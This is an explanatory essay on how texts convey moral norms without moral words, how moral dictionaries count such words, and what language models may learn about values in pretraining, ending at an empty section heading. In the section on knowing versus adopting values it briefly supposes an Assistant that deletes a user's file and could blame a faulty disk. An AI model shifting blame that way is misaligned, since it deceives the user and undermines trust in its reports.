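# Explicit moral vocabulary and the values implicit in stories and everyday text

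## What is being counted, and why the count matters

Explicit moral vocabulary consists of words whose ordinary meaning includes a moral evaluation, such as "wrong", "unfair", "cruel" or "loyal". Computers can find these words easily, and psychologists and computational linguists count them to estimate how much moral content a text contains. But people also convey standards of conduct without these words. For example, a novelist can show a liar losing his friends without mentioning honesty. A standard that a text relies on or conveys without stating it is called an implicit norm.

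Researchers who study language have long asked how much of a text's moral content lies in its words and how much lies outside them. The question now matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they learn from large amounts of text. Researchers disagree about what these models learn about human values, and part of the disagreement is about which texts can teach them.

### How a language model learns from text

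A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next in a text, given everything before it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over a huge corpus of web pages, books, forum posts, manuals and other text. At each point, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a token given a probability of 50 percent and about 4.6 for one given 1 percent. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole corpus.

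That formula doesn't refer to morality, and it penalizes a wrong guess about "cruel" as much as an equally wrong guess about "slice". If a model learns anything about conduct at this stage, it does so because the knowledge helps it predict text. Suppose a boy in a story has lied to his sister and she has just found out. A model that has learned how people react to being lied to will put more probability on "furious" than on "grateful". Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026), an essay on what models absorb from human writing, argues that a model must represent something about the structure of moral reasoning to predict the next token in a piece of moral deliberation. "Must" may be too strong, since "furious" also tends to appear near "lied", and a model could make some correct predictions from that association alone.

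The model learns word meanings the same way. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the model learns what "happiness" means from the contexts in which people use the word, without anyone defining it. The post calls a model at this stage "extremely good autocomplete", which is fair, since it will continue a sermon or a ransom note if given the opening.

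Developers therefore train the model further. Some add midtraining, a later stage on a smaller, chosen set of documents. These may include synthetic documents, which a model wrote as training data. Developers then turn the model into a chatbot by using examples and feedback to train it to play a helpful character, the Assistant.

### Moral words and unstated norms

Philosophers distinguish thin moral terms, such as "good" and "wrong", which only evaluate, from thick ones, which also describe. Calling someone cruel, for example, both condemns them and roughly describes what they did. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) used this distinction in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, for which trained students labeled 16,123 Reddit comments for moral content. Their coding guide sorts thick language by the kind of concern it expresses, following moral foundations theory, a psychological theory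 that divides morality into a handful of domains. Its sample words include "compassion" and "exploit" for care, "deserve" and "favoritism" for reward in proportion to effort, "betray" for loyalty, and "duty" for authority. A moral dictionary is a fixed list of such words, sorted by category, and a program scores a text by counting the matches.

Such a count can be too high or too low. The guide contrasts treating every person "fairly" with a remark about a "fairly universal protocol", where the word only means "rather". Scoring the second use as moral is an overcount. The guide's example of the opposite error is a sports fan who vows to stay with the team whether it wins 10-0 or loses 0-10. The fan is plainly expressing loyalty without using a word for it, and a dictionary that misses the vow undercounts. Trager and colleagues conclude that people express moral concerns in a far wider range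 of language than explicit moral words, and they tell their coders to look for both.

This is why many researchers instead count moral passages, which are stretches of text that trained coders, or a classifier trained on their labels, mark as having moral content. Under the coders' guide, a passage counts only if its author communicates a moral attitude, emotion, judgment or issue, so even a good coder can leave out a text that depends on a norm but whose author expresses none of these. Four invented passages show the range.

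- Story: "Tom ate the last slice and told his sister the dog had taken it." The norm seems to be that one should not lie to escape blame.
- Instruction: "Serve your guests before yourself." The sentence states a rule of action but leaves its ground unsaid, which is that a host puts the guests' comfort first.
- Customer service: "I'm sorry your order came late. I've refunded the delivery charge." A seller who lets a customer down owes an apology and some repair.
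- Description: "She waited until the others had found their seats." One lets other people settle before looking after oneself.

None of the four contains a thin or thick moral term. "Sorry" comes nearest, but it is used to apologize, not to call something wrong. Scoring with a list of terms like those in the guide would give all four a zero. Human coders would probably do better, though a strict one might still miss the example about Tom, because the narrator reports what he did without judging it.

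The four examples are not equally strong. Almost anyone would say that Tom lied and shouldn't have. The woman waiting for the others to sit may be considerate, but she may also be shy or hoping for the seat by the door, so a reader who finds a norm there has supplied much of it. The example of the guests is difficult for a different reason, because many people would consider serving order a matter of manners, not morals. The definition of an implicit norm covers any standard of conduct, including manners. So the size of the undercount depends partly on what the person counting accepts as a norm, and a very large figure may partly reflect very broad criteria.

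### Why the size of the supply matters

The count bears on the claim that pretraining text is so full of human values that AI models learn them early and well, without anyone having to spell them out. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, holds that a model comes to understand values mostly as a by-product of learning about the world. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in "AI is easy to control" (2023) that values cannot be very complex, because children learn them within a few years; *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* quotes the passage and disputes their conclusion. Cosmos Institute describes human text as "saturated with evaluative structure", and *Alignment is proven tractable* also says that models absorb norms and moral intuitions from the way people use language. An earlier post, *Alignment By Default*, took the idea seriously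 but gave only about a 10 percent chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would, with no special effort, produce AI that acts as people would want.

These writers do not all have the same kind of text in mind. Millidge says the data is ample because "humans love to discuss values!", which refers to overt moral talk. Cosmos Institute points to ordinary uses of language, such as promises that bind a speaker and accusations that call for an answer. On its account, someone who makes an excuse accepts that a standard applies and tries to explain a departure from it. The apology in the customer-service message similarly treats lateness as a lapse without stating that sellers ought to be punctual.

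A finding that overt moral talk is rare would therefore hurt the claim more in the version where only such talk teaches values. Trager and colleagues note that explicitly moral language is uncommon in everyday interactions, and even on forums they had chosen for their moral interest, they found too few moral comments to rely on random sampling. That version leaves little text to learn values from, but if refund notes and remarks about seating also teach values, the relevant text may include a large part of everything people write about one another.

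Explicit moral vocabulary can be a small share of a pretraining corpus and still amount to a great deal of text. One percent of a ten-trillion-word corpus is a hundred billion words, far more than anyone reads in a lifetime, so rarity by itself doesn't show that a model lacks material. Ordinary text might still add coverage of moral questions that people rarely debate because they already agree on them. A model that learned only from arguments, which tend to be about contested subjects like abortion and taxes, might know those cases better than the settled ones. A count alone can't confirm this conjecture.

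A larger supply of implicit values is not necessarily a better one. Cosmos Institute concedes that models "inherit all of us", including our corner-cutting. The sentence about Tom relies on a norm against lying, but it also gives an example of a lie and a plausible culprit. A model trained to predict the sentence is exposed to both the norm and the example, though someone counting norms would record only the norm.

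### From the text to the model

Arguments about norm-rich text tend to conflate whether the text carries a norm, whether the model learns it, and whether the model adopts it. It helps to keep these questions separate because each needs its own evidence.

Whether the sentence about Tom carries a norm against lying depends on what competent readers take from it. A researcher could settle this without any AI by asking people how they read the sentence and checking whether they agree. To find out whether a model has learned the norm, the researcher has to test the model, for example by having it continue the story or asking it whether the sister has grounds for complaint, and then compare its answers with people's. The model may do badly even where readers all agree, perhaps because it learned a shallower pattern that was good enough for predicting text. A correct answer also doesn't show where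 the model learned the norm, since it could have learned about lying from an advice column and nothing from stories like this one.

To test for adoption, the researcher has to put the model in Tom's place. Suppose an Assistant helping with someone's files deletes one by mistake, and the owner asks where it went. The Assistant can admit the mistake or blame a faulty disk, and even a sound judgment of Tom doesn't settle which it will do.

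Knowing a value, in this sense, means being able to recognize it and predict how it bears on a case, while adopting it means being disposed to act on it. People often know values they haven't adopted. A competent swindler knows what honesty requires and what trusting people expect, and needs that knowledge to swindle them. Cosmos Institute gives the milder example of an actor who can play a saint and a villain with equal skill, which doesn't make the actor a saint.

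The distinction is central to an exchange about Belrose and Pope's essay. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, accused them of confusing an AI's ability to figure out what humans want with its caring about it. He said nobody had ever disputed the first, and he called the second the hard part. Pope replied beneath the post that Soares had misread them, and that they had meant human values are easy for a model to internalize and connect to its decisions, as well as easy to know. Both accept that knowing values differs from adopting them, but they disagree about how far apart the two are in a system that learns as language models do.

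*Alignment is proven tractable* cites an early result that shows how a similar gap can open. It comes from research on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human feedback. Human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger model had presumably absorbed more about language and people, but it lacked the disposition to do as the user asked. The result concerns following instructions, not moral conduct, so it is only an analogy for the case of values.

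The word "adopt" is an awkward fit for a model that has only been pretrained. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, points out that human brains keep expectations and desires separate, whereas a pretrained model outputs whatever it predicts will come next, so there is no clear difference between its predicting a word and its wanting that word. Such a model will continue Tom's side of the story with another lie and the shop's side with another apology, and neither tells us much about its own standards, if it has any. Whether a model has adopted a value is easier to test once developers have trained it to play one character, because an observer can then check whether the Assistant stays honest from one conversation to the next. One can still examine what a pretrained model tends to write when nothing in the prompt pushes it either way, and Cosmos Institute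 expects the norms of the training text to show in that default behavior.

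## How a text conveys a norm without moral words

Most readers would find a standard of conduct in at least three of the four passages about Tom, the guests, the late order and the seats, although none of the passages uses a moral term. Linguists, philosophers and sociologists have several explanations for this, most of them older than language models. They disagree about how much of the standard comes from the words and how much from the reader, which matters for a language model because it begins training with no prior knowledge.

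### Judging people by describing what they did

Appraisal theory is a linguistic framework for classifying how speakers evaluate people and things. In its terms, a speaker inscribes an evaluation by using a word such as "cruel", and invokes one by choosing facts that lead the listener to the same verdict. Martin and White (2005), in *The Language of Evaluation*, grade invoked evaluations by how much freedom they leave the listener. Their examples concern the treatment of Aboriginal Australians and draw on a 1992 speech by Prime Minister Paul Keating and a song by Archie Roach. The last column below adapts the sentence about Tom to each grade.

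| Way of evaluating | Martin and White's example | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Inscribed in a word | "it was our ignorance and our prejudice" | Tom dishonestly blamed the dog. |
| Provoked by a metaphor | "we fenced them in like sheep" | Tom wriggled out of it like an eel. |
| Flagged by emphasis or surprise | "we smashed their way of life" | Tom even told his sister the dog had taken it. |
| Afforded by bare facts | "we brought the diseases" | Tom told his sister the dog had taken it. |

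Flagging is the least obvious of these. Peter White (2014), in *The attitudinal work of news journalism images*, cites an Australian newspaper report that the telephone company Telstra had stopped sponsoring a suicide prevention line "just days after" announcing a half-yearly profit of $2.34 billion. Those three words show that the reporter found the timing remarkable, without criticizing anyone, so the reporter shares responsibility for the verdict that readers are likely to reach. A writer who gives only the bare facts leaves that responsibility to the reader.

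The sentences about Tom and about the woman who waits for the others to sit belong in the bottom row. "She waited, though her feet hurt, until the others had found their seats" would belong one row higher, because "though her feet hurt" implies that waiting was more than one would expect of her.

"Serve your guests before yourself" states a rule openly, in the imperative, and leaves out only the evaluation and the reason. Martin and White describe a scale from grammar to vocabulary that starts with the bare command "Go", passes through "You should go" and "It'd be unfair for you to go", and ends with words like "selfish". The sentence about the guests is at the "Go" end. A moral dictionary misses it because dictionaries list words and this norm is expressed in the grammar. Counting imperatives would be a poor remedy, since it would also count ordinary instructions such as "Preheat the oven".

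The framework is also relevant to whether seating and serving are moral matters. Martin and White divide judgments of people into social esteem, which covers how unusual, capable or determined someone is, and social sanction, which covers honesty and ethics. They list "polite" and "rude" under ethics, alongside "fair" and "cruel", so by their classification all four passages concern ethical conduct.

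Martin and White warn against applying their own word lists mechanically, like a dictionary. "Slow" is an insult when said of a pupil but a compliment in "slow food". Evaluation in one part of a text can also affect how readers interpret other parts. In a passage praising the traditional designs that senior Warlpiri men painted on the doors of a school, the word "achievement" could at first mean only that they had finished the job. By its second use, after several lines of praise, it clearly means that they had done something good. Similarly, if a story opened by calling Tom a sneak, a reader would interpret the incident with the dog accordingly, even if the sentences describing it contained no moral words.

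The boundary between inscribing and invoking is not sharp. Peter White accepts that some cases are borderline and proposes several criteria for sorting them, including how visible the author is as a judge and how stable a word's evaluative associations are across contexts. In *Redefining Attitude for studying explicit and indirect evaluations of human behaviour*, Vilar-Lluch (2022) re-examines the distinction to make it easier to apply, but two careful analysts could still classify the same passage differently.

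### What an apology takes for granted

Philosophers of language distinguish two kinds of unstated content that help explain the customer-service passage. One is presupposition, which is what a speaker takes for granted. It usually remains when the sentence is turned into a question or a denial. A speaker who asks "Did the shop apologize for the delay?" or says "The shop never apologized for the delay" takes for granted that there was a delay. Both sentences also suggest that the delay was a fault, and someone who disagrees will want to object to the question instead of answering it.

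An implicature, a term from Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), is something a hearer works out by asking why a cooperative speaker would say this particular thing. Speakers can cancel a conversational implicature without contradicting themselves. "Some of the guests have arrived" suggests that others haven't, but the speaker can add "in fact, all of them have".

"I'm sorry your order came late" presupposes that the order came late. It is less clear whether it presupposes a duty to deliver on time, because people also say "I'm sorry your grandmother died" without admitting fault. The refund suggests a duty more strongly. A customer who reads that the shop has returned the delivery charge will look for a reason, and the obvious one is that the shop owed prompt delivery and is making up for its failure. But the shop could cancel that inference by adding that its terms promise no delivery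 date and the refund is a gesture of goodwill. The duty in this passage is therefore partly an implicature, and a fairly weak one.

A full apology commits the speaker to the view that something was wrong, so "I apologize for the delay, though there was nothing wrong with it" is hard to make sense of. The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Relations in Public* (1971), described people who apologize as splitting into two parts, one guilty of the offense and the other siding with the rule.

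The sentence about Tom also contains a less obvious presupposition, which is Tom's own. People shift blame only when they expect blame, so his story about the dog suggests that taking the last slice was an offense in that household. The sentence thus gives some evidence of a norm about sharing food. It gives no comparable evidence of the norm against lying, which most readers notice, because nobody in the sentence reacts to the lie or tries to excuse it. The narrator gives the facts that make Tom's story a lie, but the objection to lying comes from readers.

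Computer scientists who build programs to detect viewpoints in text also find values hard to spot. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026), a review of 227 papers, concludes that this is because values are such high-level constructs. It lists signs of a writer's leanings that researchers look for, including implied blame and constructions such as "mistakes were made", which admits a fault without saying whose it was.

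### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Thick terms such as "cruel" count as explicit moral vocabulary only if evaluation is part of their meaning, and philosophers disagree about whether it is. Bernard Williams, who popularized the idea of thick concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), held that whether words like "treachery", "brutality" and "courage" apply depends on the facts, and that these words also give people reasons to act. He doubted that anyone could remove the evaluation and keep a neutral description that applied to exactly the same cases. Someone who didn't understand why people mind treachery might learn a list of treacherous acts but wouldn't know whether a new act belonged on it.

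Pekka Väyrynen, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), argues that the evaluation conveyed by words like "lewd" and "cruel" comes from how people use them and is not part of their meaning. Someone who sees nothing wrong with sexual display will hesitate to call a show "lewd", but also to say that it isn't lewd, since even the denial suggests that lewdness would have been a defect. The evaluation thus behaves like background that speakers take for granted, and Väyrynen thinks that speakers can cancel it in the right setting. If he is right, a strict count of words that evaluate by their meaning would include only "good", "wrong" and the other thin terms. In practice, researchers would still count "cruel", because its association with condemnation is so stable.

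Willemsen, Reuter and their colleagues tested the dispute experimentally. They showed people statements such as "Tom is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Tom", or the same statement with "friendly" and "positive", and asked whether the speaker was contradicting herself. If evaluation were part of the meaning of both words, both statements should sound contradictory. Participants found the statements with negative terms significantly more contradictory than those with positive terms. The team later found this asymmetry, which they call the polarity effect, in statements about groups, in generalizations like "People are rude", and even with the thin terms "good" and "bad".

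Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, ran three more experiments to explain the effect. In the first, which used an adapted version of the test, very few participants thought a speaker could withdraw the evaluation from a negative term, but many thought a speaker could withdraw it from a positive one. In the second, participants rated good behavior as more to be expected than bad behavior. In the third, the researchers varied whether a person in a short story met an expectation or exceeded it. Participants took a positive term to convey little or no praise when the person only met the expectation, and strong praise when the person exceeded it.

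These results don't fully support either philosopher. The negative terms behave much as they would if evaluation were part of their meaning, while the positive ones fit Väyrynen's view better. But "good" surely evaluates by its meaning if any word does, and people were more willing to cancel its evaluation than that of "bad". So we can't tell whether an evaluation is part of a word's meaning just from how easily people cancel it.

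The explanation in terms of expectations is more useful for the question of undercounting. Willemsen and colleagues use "zone of moral indifference" for conduct that is good but no better than people expect. The woman who waits for the others to sit is probably in that zone. Calling her considerate would give her little credit, so a narrator has little reason to use the word. If writers generally behave this way, they will use moral words mostly for conduct that breaks a norm or far exceeds it, and a word count will be least informative about the norms that nearly everyone follows. This is an inference from experiments on short statements and stories. The experiments didn't measure how often writers describe ordinary decency without comment.

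### Stories and their point

William Labov and Joshua Waletzky (1967) studied the stories that ordinary people tell aloud about their own lives. They noticed that a bare sequence of events leaves a listener asking "so what?" Tellers prevent this with what Labov and Waletzky called evaluation, the parts of a story that show why it was worth telling. Labov later distinguished external evaluation, where the teller pauses to explain the point, from embedded evaluation, where the teller conveys it through what people in the story said or did. Tellers can also mention something that did not happen, as in "Nobody got up to help him," which implies that somebody might have been expected to.

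By this standard, the sentence about Tom is hardly a story, because it reports two events in order and gives no reason for reporting them. Adding "She didn't speak to him for a week" would supply embedded evaluation without using a moral word. Even a reader who had no view about lying would then have a reason to think that Tom's sister minded what he had done. But evaluation in Labov's sense is broader than morality. A teller may only want to show that a fight was frightening or a fish enormous, so a researcher who treated every evaluated story as moral would count too many moral stories.

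In *The Value of Narrativity in the Representation of Reality* (1980), the historian Hayden White compared modern histories with the medieval Annals of Saint Gall, a list of years with brief entries about hard winters, deaths and battles. Unlike the annals, which just stop, a history has an ending, and White argued that events can form an ending only in light of some moral order. He closed by asking whether anyone could narrate without moralizing, and evidently thought not. On that view, every true story in a training corpus would carry norms.

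Others have explained what holds a story together without appealing to morality. Louis Mink, in *Narrative Form as a Cognitive Instrument* (1978), treated narrative as a way of grasping many events as a whole. Noël Carroll later argued that stories depend on causal connections, in which earlier events help make later ones possible. An account of how a glacier formed a valley has a beginning and an end, and readers can follow it without a moral. White could reply that such an account isn't narrative in his sense, but that would make his thesis nearly true by definition.

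These objections don't rule out a weaker claim, that stories about people who want things from one another often depend on what those people owe one another. But the moral order an ending implies need not be decent. If Tom's story ended with the dog shut outside and Tom enjoying his slice, a reader could conclude that lying works.

### What listeners fill in

The best-known example of an unstated norm comes from a story told by a child aged two years and nine months: "The baby cried. The mommy picked it up." Two psychologists published the story in a 1963 collection. Joyce (2024), in *Where did “The baby cried…” come from?*, traced the sentences back to that collection and found 743 citations of works that quote them. The sociologist Harvey Sacks made them famous. In *On the Analysability of Stories by Children*, Sacks (1972) pointed out that people hear the mommy as the baby's mother, although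 the child didn't say "its mommy". They also hear that she picked the baby up after it cried and because it cried.

Sacks explained this with rules that he thought listeners follow without noticing. "Baby" and "mommy" both belong to a set of categories, the family, and listeners hear two people as coming from the same set when they can. Families come in units, as baseball teams do, so listeners assume the two people belong to the same family. People associate crying with babies, which is why adults may praise a small child for acting like a big boy when he holds back tears. Listeners also know the norm "A mother ought to try to soothe her crying baby". If a norm can connect two actions, they assume that the second complies with it and that the people involved are the ones it applies to.

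The norm explains less in this account than people sometimes suppose. Sacks noted that listeners who hear about a first baseman and then a third baseman will put both on the same team, though neither player owes the other anything. He said only that the norm "may have operated in combination" with this grouping. The norm better explains why the second event seems to follow from the first, but a listener who knew only that mothers usually pick up crying babies, not that they should, might hear the sentences the same way.

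Joyce mentions a variation, discussed by the linguist Robin Lakoff, that helps separate what is usual from what is required. In it, the mommy ate a salami sandwich instead. A listener who knew only what mothers usually do would be surprised, while one who also held the norm might start to blame her.

Joyce quotes Emanuel Schegloff, who was a founder of conversation analysis along with Sacks, warning that observations based on such assumptions can "steer analysis into dangerous, shallow waters". An analyst may attribute to the text a norm that only the analyst had in mind. The warning applies most clearly to the woman waiting for a seat, because her motives are unclear from the sentence.

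Complaints provide firmer evidence because someone usually answers them. Drew (1998), in *Complaints about transgressions and misconduct*, examined how people complain about others in ordinary conversation. According to Lurcuck (2021), in *Affiliating and Disaffiliating with Complaints*, a thesis that Drew supervised, he found that complainers tell a story, spell out the offense, show indignation, and stress that the behavior was extreme or repeated. In one telephone call that Lurcuck reproduces, Lesley tells Joyce that she is "boiling about something". A man they both know had greeted her at a vicarage sale by remarking that she was still trying to buy something for nothing. In the lines that Lurcuck prints, Lesley doesn't call him rude, but reports what he said and how angry she is, and leaves Joyce to connect the two.

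In *Reporting and reacting* (2000), a study of how people quote others in conversation, Elizabeth Holt found that tellers commonly comment on the quoted words only implicitly, and that the listener then assesses them explicitly. Lurcuck recounts that Sacks saw similar evidence in the replies to "You interrupted me". The sentence literally reports an event, but a person who answers with an apology, a denial or an excuse has heard an accusation. Such replies give a researcher better evidence than intuition, because they show what the other person in the conversation took the words to mean.

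People sometimes state the rule when hints fail. In another of Lurcuck's recordings, Sam asks his housemate why he keeps mentioning that a camera is filming them. The word "keep" already suggests that the housemate is doing something wrong. A few seconds later, Sam tells him outright that he isn't supposed to mention it.

In other settings people stay indirect throughout. *Somewhere between evil and normal*, a study of a child protection helpline, describes call takers who acknowledge a caller's moral judgment by tone of voice or a "tut". The shop is similarly reserved in its note about the late order, accepting the customer's grievance without condemning anyone. But the note is in writing, and a written record of the helpline calls would lose much of the tone.

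### Is the norm in the text or in the reader?

All of these accounts depend on a reader who already has some idea of how people should behave. Peter White quotes an editorial which noted that George W. Bush became president with 537,000 fewer votes than his opponent. Many readers would conclude that something had gone wrong, but a Republican might not. Martin and White give another example from Roach's song, which describes how white authorities took him from his family. Today the words "they took us away" alone make most listeners condemn the authorities. But Australian governments took Aboriginal children for decades and publicly defended the practice as humane, and a listener who believed them could have heard the same facts without thinking that anyone had done wrong. Martin and White therefore ask analysts to state what social position they read from and whether they are going along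 with a text or resisting it.

This suggests that a single sentence of bare facts doesn't contain its norm. Readers supply the objection to lying in Tom's sentence, so collections of norms that readers have written down for such sentences partly reflect those readers' own values.

A language model, however, learns from a vast number of sentences, and one may supply what another leaves out. In other stories, a sister finds out what her brother did and stops speaking to him, or a parent sends him to bed. Shops apologize for late orders but not for punctual ones. Employees explain why they missed a meeting but seldom why they attended one. A model that gives "sorry" a higher probability after "your order came late" than after "your order came on time" will get a lower average penalty in training. It can learn these patterns without seeing a moral word or already believing that sellers have duties.

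Excuses are especially informative about norms. Stivers, Chalfoun and Rossi (2024), in *To err is human but to persist is diabolical*, found that people are more likely to reproach someone for breaking a norm of conversation if that person hasn't explained why. A learner that attended only to reproaches would miss many of the violations that people had already explained, but it could find some of them by noticing what people make excuses for.

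Reactions can also help a learner distinguish what is common from what people require. Willemsen and colleagues separate expectations about what people do from expectations about what they ought to do. People in Spain tend to eat dinner late, and a Spaniard who ate early might surprise others. But people are likely to blame or punish someone who breaks a social or moral norm. The two kinds of expectation usually go together, and people readily infer that what everyone does is what everyone should do. A learner that looked only at frequencies could make the same mistake, but it could correct this by also learning how people react to exceptions.

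Explicit moral words still play a part. If Holt's listeners typically respond to a quoted insult by calling it awful, then transcripts of such talk pair a description with a verdict. A learner can use these pairs to interpret descriptions that come without a verdict. A small amount of moral vocabulary could therefore help it learn from a much larger amount of plain description, as the word "sneak" would help a reader judge what Tom did next. Experiments would have to show how much this helps in practice.

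A learner would recover some norms badly from text. Robles (2011), in *The Interactive Achievement of Morality in Everyday Talk*, draws on the sociologist Harold Garfinkel to argue that conversation depends on tacit expectations, and that people threaten their common ground when they openly question those expectations. People rarely mention such expectations while everyone respects them. Few people write about waiting for others to sit, and fewer explain why. A learner would have to rely on the occasional passage in which a guest sits down too early and the host gives them a disapproving look.

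Punishment can also mislead. Companies sometimes fire employees who report fraud, and a learner that treated every punishment as a sign of wrongdoing would conclude that reporting fraud is wrong. To correct this, it would need texts in which people object to the firing, and people who object tend to use words like "unfair". Explicit moral talk may therefore matter most where a community's practice differs from its considered judgment. Even the norm in Sacks's example assigns the duty of comforting a baby to its mother and doesn't mention the father. A learner that learned the norm from stories would probably learn that division of labor too, because the stories contain both.

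Williams considered someone in a position much like this learner's, an observer who studies a community whose values he doesn't share. He thought a perceptive observer could understand a thick concept from the inside, well enough to predict how the community would apply it to new cases, without holding the value that gave the concept its point.

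## Counting moral words and moral passages

To score a text with a moral dictionary, a program splits the text into words and looks up each one. When it finds a match, it adds one to the count for that word's category, such as care or authority. It then divides the count by the length of the text:

score for a category = matching words ÷ all words in the text

A 200-word letter containing "obey", "lawful" and "command" once each would score 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5 percent, for authority. The method requires few resources, and anyone can check which words produced a score. Researchers have used it on sermons, political speeches, tweets and digitized books.

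### The Moral Foundations Dictionary and its successors

The best-known list is the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek used in a 2009 study of liberal and conservative sermons. Its main categories are the five foundations that moral foundations theory then recognized: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, in *Twentieth century morality* (2019), describe how six researchers compiled it. They listed associations, synonyms and antonyms for the core ideas of each foundation, then deleted words that were only distantly related to the idea or whose primary meaning wasn't moral. They deleted "just", presumably because people write "just a minute" far more often than "a just war". As a result, the dictionary misses moral uses of the word but avoids counting the non-moral ones.

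About half of the entries are the beginnings of words, so "venerat*" matches "venerated", "venerating" and "veneration". Written out in full, the entries come to 591 words. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares this list with two successors, MFD 2.0 and the extended MFD (eMFD).

| Dictionary | Words | How its makers found the words | Score |
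|---|---|---|---|
| MFD (2009) | 591 | Researchers' own associations, pruned by hand | Matches ÷ all words |
| MFD 2.0 (2019) | 2,104 | Typical words for each foundation, plus similar words that a program suggested and researchers checked | Matches ÷ all words |
| eMFD (2021) | About 3,200 | Words from the parts of news articles that readers highlighted as moral | Sum of weights ÷ matches |

The weights in the eMFD come from online annotators, who each highlighted the parts of a news article that expressed one assigned foundation. A word's weight for a foundation is the share of its appearances that annotators highlighted when looking for that foundation. "Suffer" has a weight of 0.32 for care because annotators looking for care highlighted it 32 percent of the time. Another expansion of the original dictionary, the *Expanded Morality Lexicon*, has 4,636 words and was used by Rezapour, Shah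 and Diesner in a 2019 paper.

The lists overlap little. Only 281 of the MFD's 591 words also appear in MFD 2.0, and almost 90 percent of the eMFD's words appear in neither. This is partly because annotators who highlight a sentence about unfair trade also highlight the ordinary words in it. The eMFD associates "tariffs" with fairness, "income" and "drivers" with care, and "tissue" with purity. Such words may help a program recognize subjects that people moralize about, but they are not explicit moral vocabulary.

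Nguyen and colleagues also compared the number of matches in each text with the text's length. The correlation was 0.59 for the MFD, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Some correlation is expected because longer texts contain more words of every kind, and the strong relationship disappeared once the researchers divided matches by length. But a correlation as high as 0.98 requires the eMFD to recognize a similar share of the words in nearly every text, whatever its subject, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from the mere presence of a match.

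### False matches and missed norms

The sentence "Tom ate the last slice and told his sister the dog had taken it" contains no evaluative words, but changing one of its 14 words can give it a moral score. MFD 2.0 lists "mother" under care, "father" under authority and "wife" under loyalty. Replacing "sister" with "mother" gives the sentence a score of 1 ÷ 14, or about 7 percent, for care. Using "father" instead gives the same score for authority, and using "wife" gives it for loyalty. The norm against lying to escape blame is the same in all three versions and does not affect the score.

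Nguyen and colleagues found the same thing in real text, using posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. MFD 2.0 scored posts containing "mother" higher for care and posts containing "father" higher for authority. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the list compilers' ideas about parents. The researchers' own classifier, trained on labeled texts, did not show this bias.

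Instructions and customer-service messages can be miscounted in similar ways. A dictionary might well list "order" and "serve" under authority because of phrases like "law and order" or "serve the king". "Serve your guests before yourself" would then score 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent, for authority, and "I'm sorry your order came late. I've refunded the delivery charge" would score 1 ÷ 11, or 9 percent. Both examples do carry a norm, about what a host owes guests or what a seller owes a customer, but the matching word is unrelated to it. In each example, the dictionary would count authority where there is none and miss the norm that is there. If a researcher only wanted to know whether the text was moral at all, the two errors would cancel out and the dictionary would look right.

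The sentence "She waited until the others had found their seats" doesn't produce even a false match of this kind. Adding words to the list wouldn't help much, because a reader approves of her for what she does, and a list that included "waited" would also count sentences about people waiting for a bus.

Other errors are simpler. MFD 2.0 contains "deify" but not "deified", so a program that doesn't first reduce words to their basic forms will miss the second. It also lists "bully" without specifying a part of speech, although the old-fashioned adjective, as in "bully for you", is a compliment. In a short text, a single word can determine the result. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 140-word post that registered for authority only because it contained "refuse" once.

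### Comparing dictionary scores with human labels

Researchers can test a dictionary by comparing its scores with the judgments of people who read the same texts. Nguyen and colleagues assembled 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had labeled by foundation, and held back a tenth of them for testing. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen text that expresses a foundation higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

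The dictionaries did better than a method that compares the average meaning of a text's words with a few key moral terms, which scored between 0.51 and 0.59. They did worse than a simple statistical classifier trained on the labels, which scored between 0.76 and 0.81. Newer dictionaries tended to beat older ones. The best method was Mformer, a language model further trained on the labels, which scored between 0.83 and 0.85. On a separate collection of short moral rules, word counting often did only slightly better than chance, although every text in that collection states a norm.

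This test doesn't measure the undercount directly, because it scored programs on identifying which foundation a text expresses, and a program can get that wrong but still detect that the text is moral. The labels were also generous, since one annotator was enough for a text to count as expressing a foundation. And Mformer had an advantage because it was trained on labels of the same kind. Still, the choice of method can change a study's conclusions. An earlier study used MFD 2.0 on forum posts about family and marriage and found every foundation except fairness prominent. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Mformer, only loyalty stood out.

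A 2021 study by Brendan Kennedy and colleagues, summarized in Trager and colleagues' coding guide, compared people's answers to a questionnaire about their moral concerns with the words in their Facebook posts. People more concerned with care, fairness or purity used more dictionary words for those foundations, but the team found no such link for authority and loyalty. Methods that used all of a person's words predicted moral concerns significantly better than methods based on moral words alone, so people's values also show in words that no moral dictionary lists. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) cites the same study for the point that word lists often miss moral judgments that depend on context.

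### When a moral word makes no moral point

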